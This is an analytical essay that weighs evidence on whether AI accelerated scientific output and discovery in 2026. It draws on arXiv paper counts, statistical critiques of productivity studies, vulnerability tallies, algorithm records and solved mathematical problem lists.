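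A February 2026 survey found that mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding agent, and economists and social scientists the most likely. Yet the number of papers grew most in mathematics. This seems to count against an effect of AI, but Contaldi infers that the number of papers depends more on how well the tools handle a field's central task than on how many people have adopted one product. The survey also predates the tenfold rise in disclosed substantive AI use among mathematicians between March and August.

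Those disclosures can't account for all the extra papers. In August, about 40% of mathematics papers were in excess of what the field's usual growth would have produced, while 24% of papers in the first 20 days of the month disclosed any use of AI. Even if all the papers disclosing AI use were written only because of AI, undisclosed use or other causes must explain the rest of the excess. Contaldi concedes that an unrelated change affecting formal fields in early 2026 would look similar in his data, although he doesn't know of one.

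### Mathematics against a mix of other fields

A field's own past is one possible counterfactual. Another is what happened in other fields over the same months, and Nee and colleagues used it to study mathematics from January to August 2026. Their method, synthetic control, builds an artificial twin of mathematics from other arXiv archives. Each archive gets a weight, and the weights minimize

average of (Mₜ − Σ wⱼ · Yⱼₜ)² + λ · Σ wⱼ²

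over the months from January 2018 to December 2025. Mₜ is the logarithm of the mathematics count in month t, adjusted for the season, and Yⱼₜ is the same quantity for archive j. No weight can be negative, and together they add up to 1. The term with λ stops the method from relying on one or two archives that happen to match well. In the result, astrophysics has a weight of 13%, condensed matter 11% and theoretical particle physics 10%, with smaller weights for the rest.

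The twin tracked mathematics closely from 2022 to 2025, with yearly gaps between −1.9% and 1.6%. For the first eight months of 2026, it predicted 42,113 entries. Mathematics actually had 47,127, which is 11.9% more than the twin and 33.5% more than the 35,307 in the same months of 2025. More than half of the increase from 2025 therefore also appears in the mix of other fields that makes up the twin.

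The 11.9% measures growth in mathematics relative to the other fields. It is not an estimate of AI's effect, because researchers in those fields use AI too. Suppose AI raised the number of papers by 30% in mathematics and by 15% everywhere else. The twin would also rise by 15%, and the measured gap would be 13% (1.30/1.15 ≈ 1.13), because the method removes any boost that all the fields share.

Nee and colleagues also extended mathematics' own trend from before ChatGPT. When they fitted the trend to data from January 2018 to November 2022, the number of papers in 2026 was 36.8% above it. When they started in January 2020 instead, the excess was 62.1%. The pandemic probably explains much of the difference, because a trend line that starts near a temporary peak rises more slowly, and an error in the slope grows with every year of extrapolation. A difference of about 3.5 percentage points in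 yearly growth, carried forward for five years, is enough to produce the gap between the two estimates.

| Mathematics papers compared with | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| The same month a year earlier | September 2026 | 108% |
| The same months a year earlier | January–August 2026 | 33.5% |
| Own trend since January 2020 | January–August 2026 | 62.1% |
| Own trend since January 2018 | January–August 2026 | 36.8% |
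| Own trend since January 2022, including the ChatGPT years | December 2025–September 2026 | 26.5% |
| A weighted mix of other archives | January–August 2026 | 11.9% |

These figures are compatible. They differ because they assume different rates of normal growth and include different amounts of the steep late-summer rise. Anyone who quotes one of them as "the effect of AI" is assuming how much growth there would have been without AI, often without saying so.

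When Nee and colleagues tried other reasonable sets of archives and starting years, the 11.9% gap ranged from 9.6% to 14.9%. They also built a twin for each of the other archives, and among the 15 with an acceptable fit, mathematics had the largest break relative to its earlier errors. Chance alone would put mathematics first one time in 15, so its rank is decent but not overwhelming evidence. When they pretended that the surge had come in an earlier year, the gaps were 1.1% for 2023, 1.9% for 2024 and −6.6% for 2025. So even in a year without a surge, the method can be off by more than half the 2026 gap.

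### Do researchers who adopt AI write more?

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the people who use AI are the ones writing the additional papers, which counts for a whole field can't show. They analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and the social-science server SSRN. They trained a detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT and on GPT-3.5 rewrites of those abstracts. They counted a researcher as having adopted AI from the month of their first flagged abstract, and compared adopters with similar researchers who had no flagged abstracts.

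Kusumegi and colleagues found that after researchers adopted AI, their output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% higher on bioRxiv and 59.8% higher on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89.3% on bioRxiv, and smaller for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This pattern makes sense if AI's main benefit at the time was help with writing English. Kusumegi and colleagues warned that they hadn't shown that AI caused the increase, and that how much researchers published might have affected when they adopted it.

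*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this dating problem can create an apparent effect where none exists. If a researcher averages one paper a month and a detector flags each paper at random with a 20% probability, a month with one paper has a 20% chance of containing a flag, and a month with three papers has a 49% chance. The supposed month of adoption, when the first flag appears, is therefore usually a busy one, averaging 1.9 papers. The month before it contains no flagged papers by definition, so it is usually a quiet one, averaging 0.8. Afterwards the researcher returns to an average of one paper a month, so output appears to have risen by 25% from the month before adoption, even though the researcher's habits never changed.

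If an author's papers arrive at random around a steady average, the false increase is 1/(1 − p) − 1, whatever that average is. Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 such authors a thousand times. They found a statistically significant increase in 99.8% of the simulations when they dated adoption by the first flag, compared with 4.9% when they assigned the dates at random.

When they replicated the original analysis on the real arXiv data, they got an average effect of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43%. They got 0.37 when they instead flagged abstracts that contained the words "data", "paper" or "find", and 0.30 when they flagged papers at random. The original type of detector gave an effect of 0.11 even when they applied it to the years before ChatGPT existed.

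The original team replied in August with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that the distortion was real but argued that it was too small to explain their result. They pointed out that a fair placebo must flag papers as often as the detector does, which was 14.7% of the time. The detector's effect was still 0.119 higher, or about 13%, than the effect of random flags at that rate.

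They also tried designs that avoid the problem. In one, they used the flags from 2023 to identify adopters and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with their output in the first half of 2022. It had risen by 17.3%, whereas the same procedure on data from before ChatGPT showed a fall of 0.9%. This design has no control group, so the 17.3% includes any general rise in output between 2022 and 2024. In another, they compared adopters with a group that included later adopters and found a difference of about 7%, which they regard as a lower bound.

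Renault and colleagues are right about the flaw, and the original 36% for arXiv is too high. With a flag rate of 14.7%, their formula gives a false increase of 17%, about half the original figure. Based on the reply, a smaller association probably remains, around 7% to 17%. This association doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since researchers with several projects near completion have more reason to try a writing tool.

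An effect of this size is also consistent with total paper counts staying close to their trend before late 2025. If one author in five used AI and wrote 12% more papers, a field's output would rise by 2.4%, about half the usual monthly scatter around Contaldi's long-run trend. The estimates describe the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, so they have little bearing on what researchers can do with the models of 2026.

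### Results per paper and papers per person

If AI saves researchers time, they could also put more into each paper. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for this in the full text of about 70,000 arXiv papers. The average number of figures, tables, theorems and lemmas per paper had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and neither had the number of theorems per 10,000 words. The share of papers linking to computer code kept rising, but without a jump. Brand also had GPT-5.4 check 4,800 proofs, reasoning that authors who used AI to proofread would make fewer mistakes. If anything, it found more errors in proofs from 2025 than in earlier ones.

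Brand then counted papers per person among researchers who had posted on arXiv before 2020. The number of papers carrying each person's name had risen noticeably, but when he divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the count was lower and fairly flat. Most of the apparent gain in productivity came from larger teams. If four researchers who would each have written one paper alone sign all four papers instead, each has four papers to their name, but the group has still produced only four.

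Brand published his analysis in June 2026, before the steepest part of the surge, and authorship has since moved in the opposite direction, toward papers with a single author. In mathematics, the share of single-author papers was steady at 28.8% from January 2022 to November 2025 and reached 37.7% in September 2026. Contaldi found that single-author mathematics papers rose by 70% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while papers with several authors rose by 33%. In condensed matter physics, single-author papers rose by 71% and papers with several authors by 13%. Experimental particle physics, where large collaborations report measurements, had no comparable shift.

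The total number of papers can mislead. In quantitative biology it fell by 3.4%, the only fall among the groups Contaldi studied, but solo-authored papers rose by 44%. Papers with several authors fell by 9%, after growing by 22% the year before. Contaldi didn't test explanations for the fall. One possible explanation is that he excluded papers listed under computer science, so the group would shrink if biologists began to list more of their work there.

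Contaldi's own paper is an example of the trend. He is its only author, and Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction. Going from the first question to a complete draft took about 3.75 hours, and he estimates it would have taken at least a working week without AI.

It is harder to tell whether the new mathematics papers come from new people. The number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 in September 2025 to 13,536 in September 2026. Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth in papers to this rise, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. But a single month is too short a window to tell new authors from more productive ones. A mathematician who goes from one paper a year to two becomes twice as likely to appear in any given September, which raises the author count without adding anyone new to the field.

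Nee and colleagues' eight-month window is better suited to the question. Submissions with a mathematics category rose by 33.6% and active authors by 17.2%, so output per author also grew. The number of authors with at least five submissions rose from 1,234 to 2,241, and the number with at least ten rose from 107 to 289. Of those with at least five submissions, 267 had posted nothing in the same months of the two preceding years, up from 90.

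### What arXiv's submission limit does to the data

On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at any time. Boboris called the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and reported that September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to Gault, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small group of authors for sending in many weak papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

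A small group can overwhelm the moderators without accounting for most of the growth. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers had at least one author who appeared on three or more papers that month. Contaldi treats this as the upper limit on the share of papers that the rule could have blocked. The real share is probably much lower, because the rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large collaborations can get around the rule by taking turns submitting.

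Submissions kept growing in the first month of the author cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October, above September's record and about 52% more than in October 2025.

From October, though, the series measures research output less well. If the count levels off in 2027, the cause could be a natural ceiling or the rule, and the totals alone won't show which. Authors who reach the limit may hold papers back until the next month, combine short papers into longer ones or post them elsewhere, and each of these would change the count even if the amount of research stayed the same. Single authorship will also become a less reliable signal, because researchers who work alone have nobody to take turns with and so now have a reason to add a co-author.

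arXiv had already tightened its rules. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for researchers who submit careless AI-generated work. These rules should have reduced the number of papers, so they can't explain the surge, which might have been larger without them. To compare 2027 with earlier years, researchers will need the number of papers people tried to submit, including those that moderators rejected.

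## Are more discoveries being made?

In 2026 people and AI systems found software flaws and solved open mathematical problems much faster than before, while most records for efficient algorithms kept improving at their old pace. METR's August note on discovery (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. METR plotted all the public series of discoveries it could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when an effect of AI might first become visible. METR counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster version of an existing algorithm. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

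METR counts all discoveries, whether or not anyone credits AI with them. A count of AI's discoveries alone would start near zero and rise steeply even if AI only solved problems that people were about to solve anyway. Noga Alon of Princeton, for example, has solved a few dozen of the thousands of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but he has stopped trying to solve more because AI can do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). If Alon would have solved three problems this year and AI solves the same three instead, AI's count rises by three, but the total is the same as it would have been without AI. The total also includes discoveries by people who used AI without saying so, but it can't show what caused a rise.

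### Software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. Most public vulnerabilities get a number in a shared catalogue, so they are easier to count than most discoveries. The table shows METR's figures for the encryption library OpenSSL, the data-transfer tool cURL, the browser Firefox and Microsoft's products. The pace column extends the 2026 count to a full year at the same rate and divides it by the 2025 count.

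| Software | 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | 2026 reports crediting AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 11 times | 18 |
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times | 26 |

The last column probably understates AI's role. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's reports mention AI, yet the company told customers in July to expect more security fixes because AI was helping defenders find more flaws.

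As searching increased, the share of cURL flaws rated low in severity fell from 7 of 9 in all of 2025 to 22 of 36 in less than half of 2026. The number rated above low rose from 2 to 14. Only 3 of those 14 came from reports that credit AI, so counting only those reports would miss most of the rise.

The security firm VulnCheck counted 10% more vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, while the number of newly catalogued vulnerabilities grew by 45%. Some of this gap may exist because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

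By mid-November, the catalogue had gained more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Clubic also reported that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%. If so, the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled too, which doesn't fit VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year. Either attackers caught up later in the year or the two comparisons cover different things.

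Part of the surge may be a backlog of old flaws. Much of this code is many years old and contains a limited number of flaws, so a better search method can find many of them at once and then have few left to find.

### Records for efficient algorithms

None of METR's seven efficiency series had clearly sped up by August. The best-measured series tracks the chess program Stockfish. A third party has each new version play 20,000 games against the same older version on the same machine, so the results reflect only the software. Stockfish has gained about 675 points on the Elo scale of playing strength since 2013, around 50 a year, with no sign of speeding up. The only change to the program credited to a language model, in July 2026, made it 0.6% faster.

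Some of the other series could hardly have shown an effect by August. Speed gains for Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, are published once a year. They were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025, and METR had no figure for 2026. The record for compressing a fixed file of Wikipedia text hasn't improved since October 2023.

The series for the nanoGPT training race is harder to interpret. It includes five contributions credited to AI, which together account for a fairly small share of the progress. The record barely improved between January and August 2025, then improved regularly from September. METR thinks unreported AI use might explain this pattern, but a single pause and recovery is weak evidence.

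One of the seven series, the matrix multiplication exponent, has broken its trend since the note came out. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and mathematicians try to lower the proven upper bound on ω. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the bound by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.371339 in 2024. In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared this to Bob Beamon's long jump.

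For matrices with a million rows, the lower exponent alone would cut the number of operations about fivefold. But ω leaves out constant factors, which can be so large that a method with a lower exponent is slower on any matrix people use. The record counts as a big mathematical discovery, but nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

### Fixed problem lists

A fixed problem list is a list of open problems chosen in advance. It prevents people from picking problems after seeing which ones AI can solve, and it lets them compare the rate of solutions over time. METR used five short lists, and the table shows the state of each in mid-August 2026.

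| List | Entries | Solved before 2026 | Solved in 2026 by mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28, counting sub-questions | 12, the last in 1998 | 0 |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The Open Problems Project (computational geometry) | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Ben Green's 100 open problems (since 2018) | 101 | 13, all since 2019 | 3, counting one half-solved problem |

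The entry from Smale's list is the Jacobian conjecture. In July, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to it in three dimensions.

Most of these lists produce too few solutions to reveal a change. Green's list comes closest, with 13 dated solutions in the seven years from 2019 to 2025, or 1.86 a year. At that pace we would expect about 1.15 solutions between January and mid-August. If solutions arrive independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing k of them when the expected number is λ:

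P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

The probability of three or more is then

1 − e^(−1.15) · (1 + 1.15 + 1.15²/2) ≈ 0.11

So even without any speedup, Green's list would have had three or more solutions in such a period about 11% of the time. One of the three solutions is also debatable, because OpenAI's model Astra settled only half of Problem 100. If we don't count it, the probability rises to 32%. The researchers Ma, Tang and Xu solved one of the other two, Problem 90, and METR doesn't credit AI with it.

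Even a large speedup would usually go undetected in this list. To bring the probability below 1%, mathematicians would have had to solve five of Green's problems by mid-August. If the pace had tripled in January, they would have reached five only about one time in four. METR is right to call the evidence from these lists weak, but a weak result from such a small list is also little evidence against a speedup.

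### The Erdős problems

A longer list should give a more precise rate. In early 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems on a website. The site started with a couple of hundred problems and had nearly 1,000 by August 2025. A year later it had 1,217, of which 565 were solved. From the beginning of 2024 to August 2025, Bloom marked 111 open problems as solved, or about 5.6 a month.

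That rate can't be compared directly with 2026 because the number of listed problems changes. If mathematicians solve 1% of the listed problems each month, a list of 200 yields two solutions a month and a list of 1,000 yields ten, even though nobody has become faster. Bloom also warns that the site's dates show when he changed a problem's status, which can be decades after somebody solved it. On Christmas morning 2025, the Cambridge student Kevin Barreto posted what he believed was the first solution of an open Erdős problem by an AI working alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems marked as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

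METR tried to avoid this problem by dating each solution to the year of the paper Bloom cites for it. The resulting series rises in 2024 and again in 2026, when AI-credited solutions multiply. METR has no good explanation for the first rise and treats the whole series as very weak evidence.

Even with perfect dates, the Erdős problems differ too much in difficulty for a simple count to measure progress. Terence Tao, a mathematician who has worked on the list, estimated that their difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude, and noted that many had never had a serious attempt. In January he thought that AI could solve only 1% to 2% of the open ones with little human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Even a single project's results can be hard to count. In May another Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of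 353 Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

Their own list avoids several of these difficulties. In August 2026 Bloom picked the problems he considered hardest and most interesting from the 652 open ones, choosing those that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. The result was 68 conjectures written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI, a research institute, then gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved two conjectures (3%), and the others solved none.

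By October 29, however, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. There is no earlier rate to compare this with, because Bloom chose only problems that were still unsolved in August. But 17 is far more than any reasonable guess about the old rate would give. Even if each conjecture had a 5% chance of being solved in any given year, which is generous for questions that have mostly occupied experts for decades, the expected number of solutions in three months would be less than one.

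The 17 solutions are not all independent, though. Many came from a single OpenAI release in October. Seven of Bloom's problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and one good idea about them could settle several at once. The list is strong evidence that hard problems were solved faster in the autumn of 2026, but it doesn't yet show whether the rate is still rising.

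### Large counts with nothing to compare them to

That October release produced the largest number of significant results so far. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Nearly all came from an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by the company's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems the model tried. Four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

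The ten results OpenAI announced in August can't be compared with the 372 in October to measure growth. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the ten as a selection, all on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. The October release included the number of attempts, and running a later model on the same 4,000 problems would give a real comparison.

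In their disclosure study of arXiv mathematics papers, Jin and colleagues found 717 records of named open problems in papers that reported substantive AI use between March and August. They list 510 as resolved, 329 by proving the conjecture and 181 by disproving it. Another 93 are partly resolved, 103 remain open and 11 are unclear. The AI model that read the papers based these labels on their authors' descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics.

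The count of 510 also has no baseline, because Jin and colleagues didn't count the open problems that mathematicians resolved without AI in those months or in earlier years. More than half of the 717 records don't include the date the problem was first posed, and of the 329 that do, only 92 are for problems from before 2000. Many may be questions that a colleague raised in a paper two or three years ago, and mathematicians have always answered large numbers of those without AI.

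Easy problems can push such counts much higher. Left to Solve, a website that an 18-year-old student in France launched on November 26, offers open problems to anyone with an AI coding agent. Within days it reported 2,616 as solved, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many come from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, which is full of small conjectures that few people have looked at. The website checks proofs in Lean, which can confirm only that a proof matches the formal statement, so an agent can prove the wrong statement if someone has translated the problem incorrectly. The website keeps separate categories for these cases and for results that were already known.

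First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, was a much more careful test. Its contributors supplied ten problems from their own research that they had already solved, with short proofs they had never published or put online. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing their source, with two or three referees per solution. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade.

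This shows that AI systems could solve real research problems whose answers they couldn't have looked up, but not how many they solve in practice. The seven is also the best result from four systems combined, so a mathematician using only one might have got fewer. Every problem was known to have a short proof, but researchers don't know whether an open problem has one. First Proof therefore measures capability, the first rung of the ladder, and provides little evidence about the number of discoveries.

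### What the Millennium problems add

In the 26 years before METR published its note, mathematicians solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. The list changed more in the three months after the note than in those 26 years.

On September 8 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The official problem has several versions, and the proof covers those with an outside force (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said that the problem "has apparently been settled". On November 20 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced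 a stronger Navier–Stokes result.

The same day, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day using several independent proof checkers, according to their statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). This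 is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

Even leaving out Yang–Mills, two solutions in one year strongly suggest that the rate has changed. At the old rate of one solution every 26 years, the chance of two or more in a given year is about 1 in 1,400. A single solution is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even if the true rate had been five times higher, the chance would still be below 2%.

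Two solutions in a year provide almost no evidence of how fast AI-assisted research is growing, because they are statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about one every four years to seven a year. The list also has only seven problems, so it can't show exponential growth for long. The rate of solutions must eventually fall as the problems run out, however good AI becomes.

The solutions also depend on one another, so the simple calculation overstates how certain we can be. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Jacobian conjecture, the stronger Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's October release already contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians regard as a stepping stone to the full one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). A few people with access to the best unreleased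 models can produce a cluster of famous results, and a year with fewer could follow without any loss of ability.

Forecasts are a better benchmark than the historical rate because forecasters can take recent progress into account. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, professional-level forecasters gave a 10% probability that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. So the Riemann proof surprised even people who already expected fast progress, but it was much less surprising than the historical rate implies.

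The Riemann hypothesis also shows how hard it is to know what would have happened without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a 900-page proof without AI, and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it. If it is correct, mathematicians would have had a proof at about the same time without AI, so AI would have added almost nothing to the number of discoveries, even though it contributed a great deal to the first verified proof. Prizes would be an even slower measure. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge's proof qualifies for its prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

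### Why some fields sped up and others didn't

METR suggests that spending could explain some of the difference. People have paid for a lot of AI time to look for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic alone announced up to $100 million in free use of its model Mythos Preview to find and fix them. In mathematics, the Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a piece of a word), which might have cost a customer several million dollars or more.

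Most of the mathematics was far cheaper. The successful attempts behind OpenAI's ten August results used about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. These figures leave out much or all of the cost of failed attempts. Still, lack of money doesn't convincingly explain the slow progress on nanoGPT, where the AI researcher Jerry Tworek observed that people had spent a lot of tokens for little result.

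Easy checking may be necessary for a speedup, but it clearly isn't enough. It could help because an AI system can make thousands of attempts if a computer can tell which ones worked, and companies can train models on tasks with automatic feedback. Lean checks proofs, and a program that crashes on command confirms a vulnerability. But efficiency records haven't shown a similar speedup, even though they are just as easy to check: Stockfish plays 20,000 games, and nanoGPT's training runs are timed.

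Part of the difference may come from the way we count. Vulnerabilities and solved problems add up, whereas a record only moves when somebody beats everything that came before. Suppose that every attempt at a record is an independent draw from the same range of possible results. The expected number of records in n attempts is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which grows very slowly. Going from 1,000 attempts to 2,000 adds only about 0.7 records on average, while doubling the attempts on a large stock of unsolved problems could double the number of solutions. Real attempts build on each other, so this model is too pessimistic about records. It does show that the same increase in effort can look like a surge in one series and like nothing in another. It also fits the jump in the matrix exponent, which came from a much better method and not from more attempts with the old ones.

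Secrecy affects both how much progress the data show and when they show it. AI companies have good reasons to keep faster training methods secret, so public efficiency records may miss some of the progress. In mathematics, OpenAI said in September that its model had resolved more than 100 further open problems, and it published its results on October 6. A chart by publication date therefore shows a sudden jump that day for work done over a longer period.

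METR's last explanation is data quality. Where discoveries are hard to track, wrong dates and missing entries smooth out a series and can hide a real change. This is a bigger problem for the claim about science as a whole than for the seven efficiency records. Chemists, biologists and most physicists have no equivalent of a solved conjecture or a catalogue number to count, and they judge each other's work by its quality. METR's series cover the fields where discoveries are easiest to count, and in many of these a computer can also check AI's answers. A real speedup there could be much larger than the one in the rest of science.

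## Does more output mean more knowledge?

In most fields, the case for faster science rests largely on the number of papers. In *Could AI slow science?*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) doubt that this number is a good measure of progress. They describe a "production-progress paradox": the annual number of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress stayed constant or slowed by every available measure. They expect AI to widen the gap because people are using it to produce papers faster, while the real bottlenecks are elsewhere. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

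Kapoor and Narayanan think it is very clear that progress has slowed relative to the money and people put into research. They are less sure that total progress has slowed. If the number of researchers doubles while the total number of discoveries per year stays the same, each researcher makes half as many on average, but knowledge still grows by the same amount every year.

Some of their evidence is ambiguous. They cite Matt Clancy's analysis of the share of Nobel-winning discoveries made in the 20 years before the prize, which fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. The decline could mean that great discoveries have become rarer. It could also mean that they have become more common and wait longer for a prize, because the committees award about the same number every year. The argument depends more on two large studies, one of economic growth and one of citations.

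### Growth per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured the output of research by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while this growth rate fell by a little less than half. Growth per researcher therefore fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. They found declines in almost every case they studied, including computer chips, crop yields and cancer treatment.

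Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises output by a constant percentage. Going from 1,000 transistors on a chip to 2,000 counts for as much as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. By this definition a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

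These figures don't rule out a speedup from AI. Research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year, doubling every 13 years, to keep growth constant. If AI agents can do the work of additional researchers, as Noah Smith argues, effort could grow much faster than that.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separate how many ideas research produces from how much growth those ideas produce, which Bloom and colleagues combine. The magazine Asterisk illustrates the difference with seeds. If researchers breed better varieties but farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate and the researchers look unproductive. Fort and colleagues used patents to measure ideas. In 45 years of data on US firms, they found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. According to Asterisk, which described an earlier version of the study,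 firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

Patents are also an imperfect measure, since firms sometimes file them to block competitors. But the criticism weakens the study as evidence about knowledge. Growth per researcher can fall because laboratories discover less or because companies get less value from those discoveries, and Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on the first explanation.

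### The disruption index

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used citations to measure how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. For each paper, they looked at what other researchers cited over the next five years and calculated the CD index:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Scores run from −1 to 1. With F = 60, B = 20 and R = 20, the score is 0.4.

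An important paper can have a low score. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 because it made earlier models obsolete. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure also led to a Nobel Prize, but it scores −0.22 because later researchers kept citing the theorems behind it.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruption score fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. But the number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, while the number of other papers grew enormously. Taken at face value, the steady number of highly disruptive papers is evidence that progress stayed constant rather than slowed.

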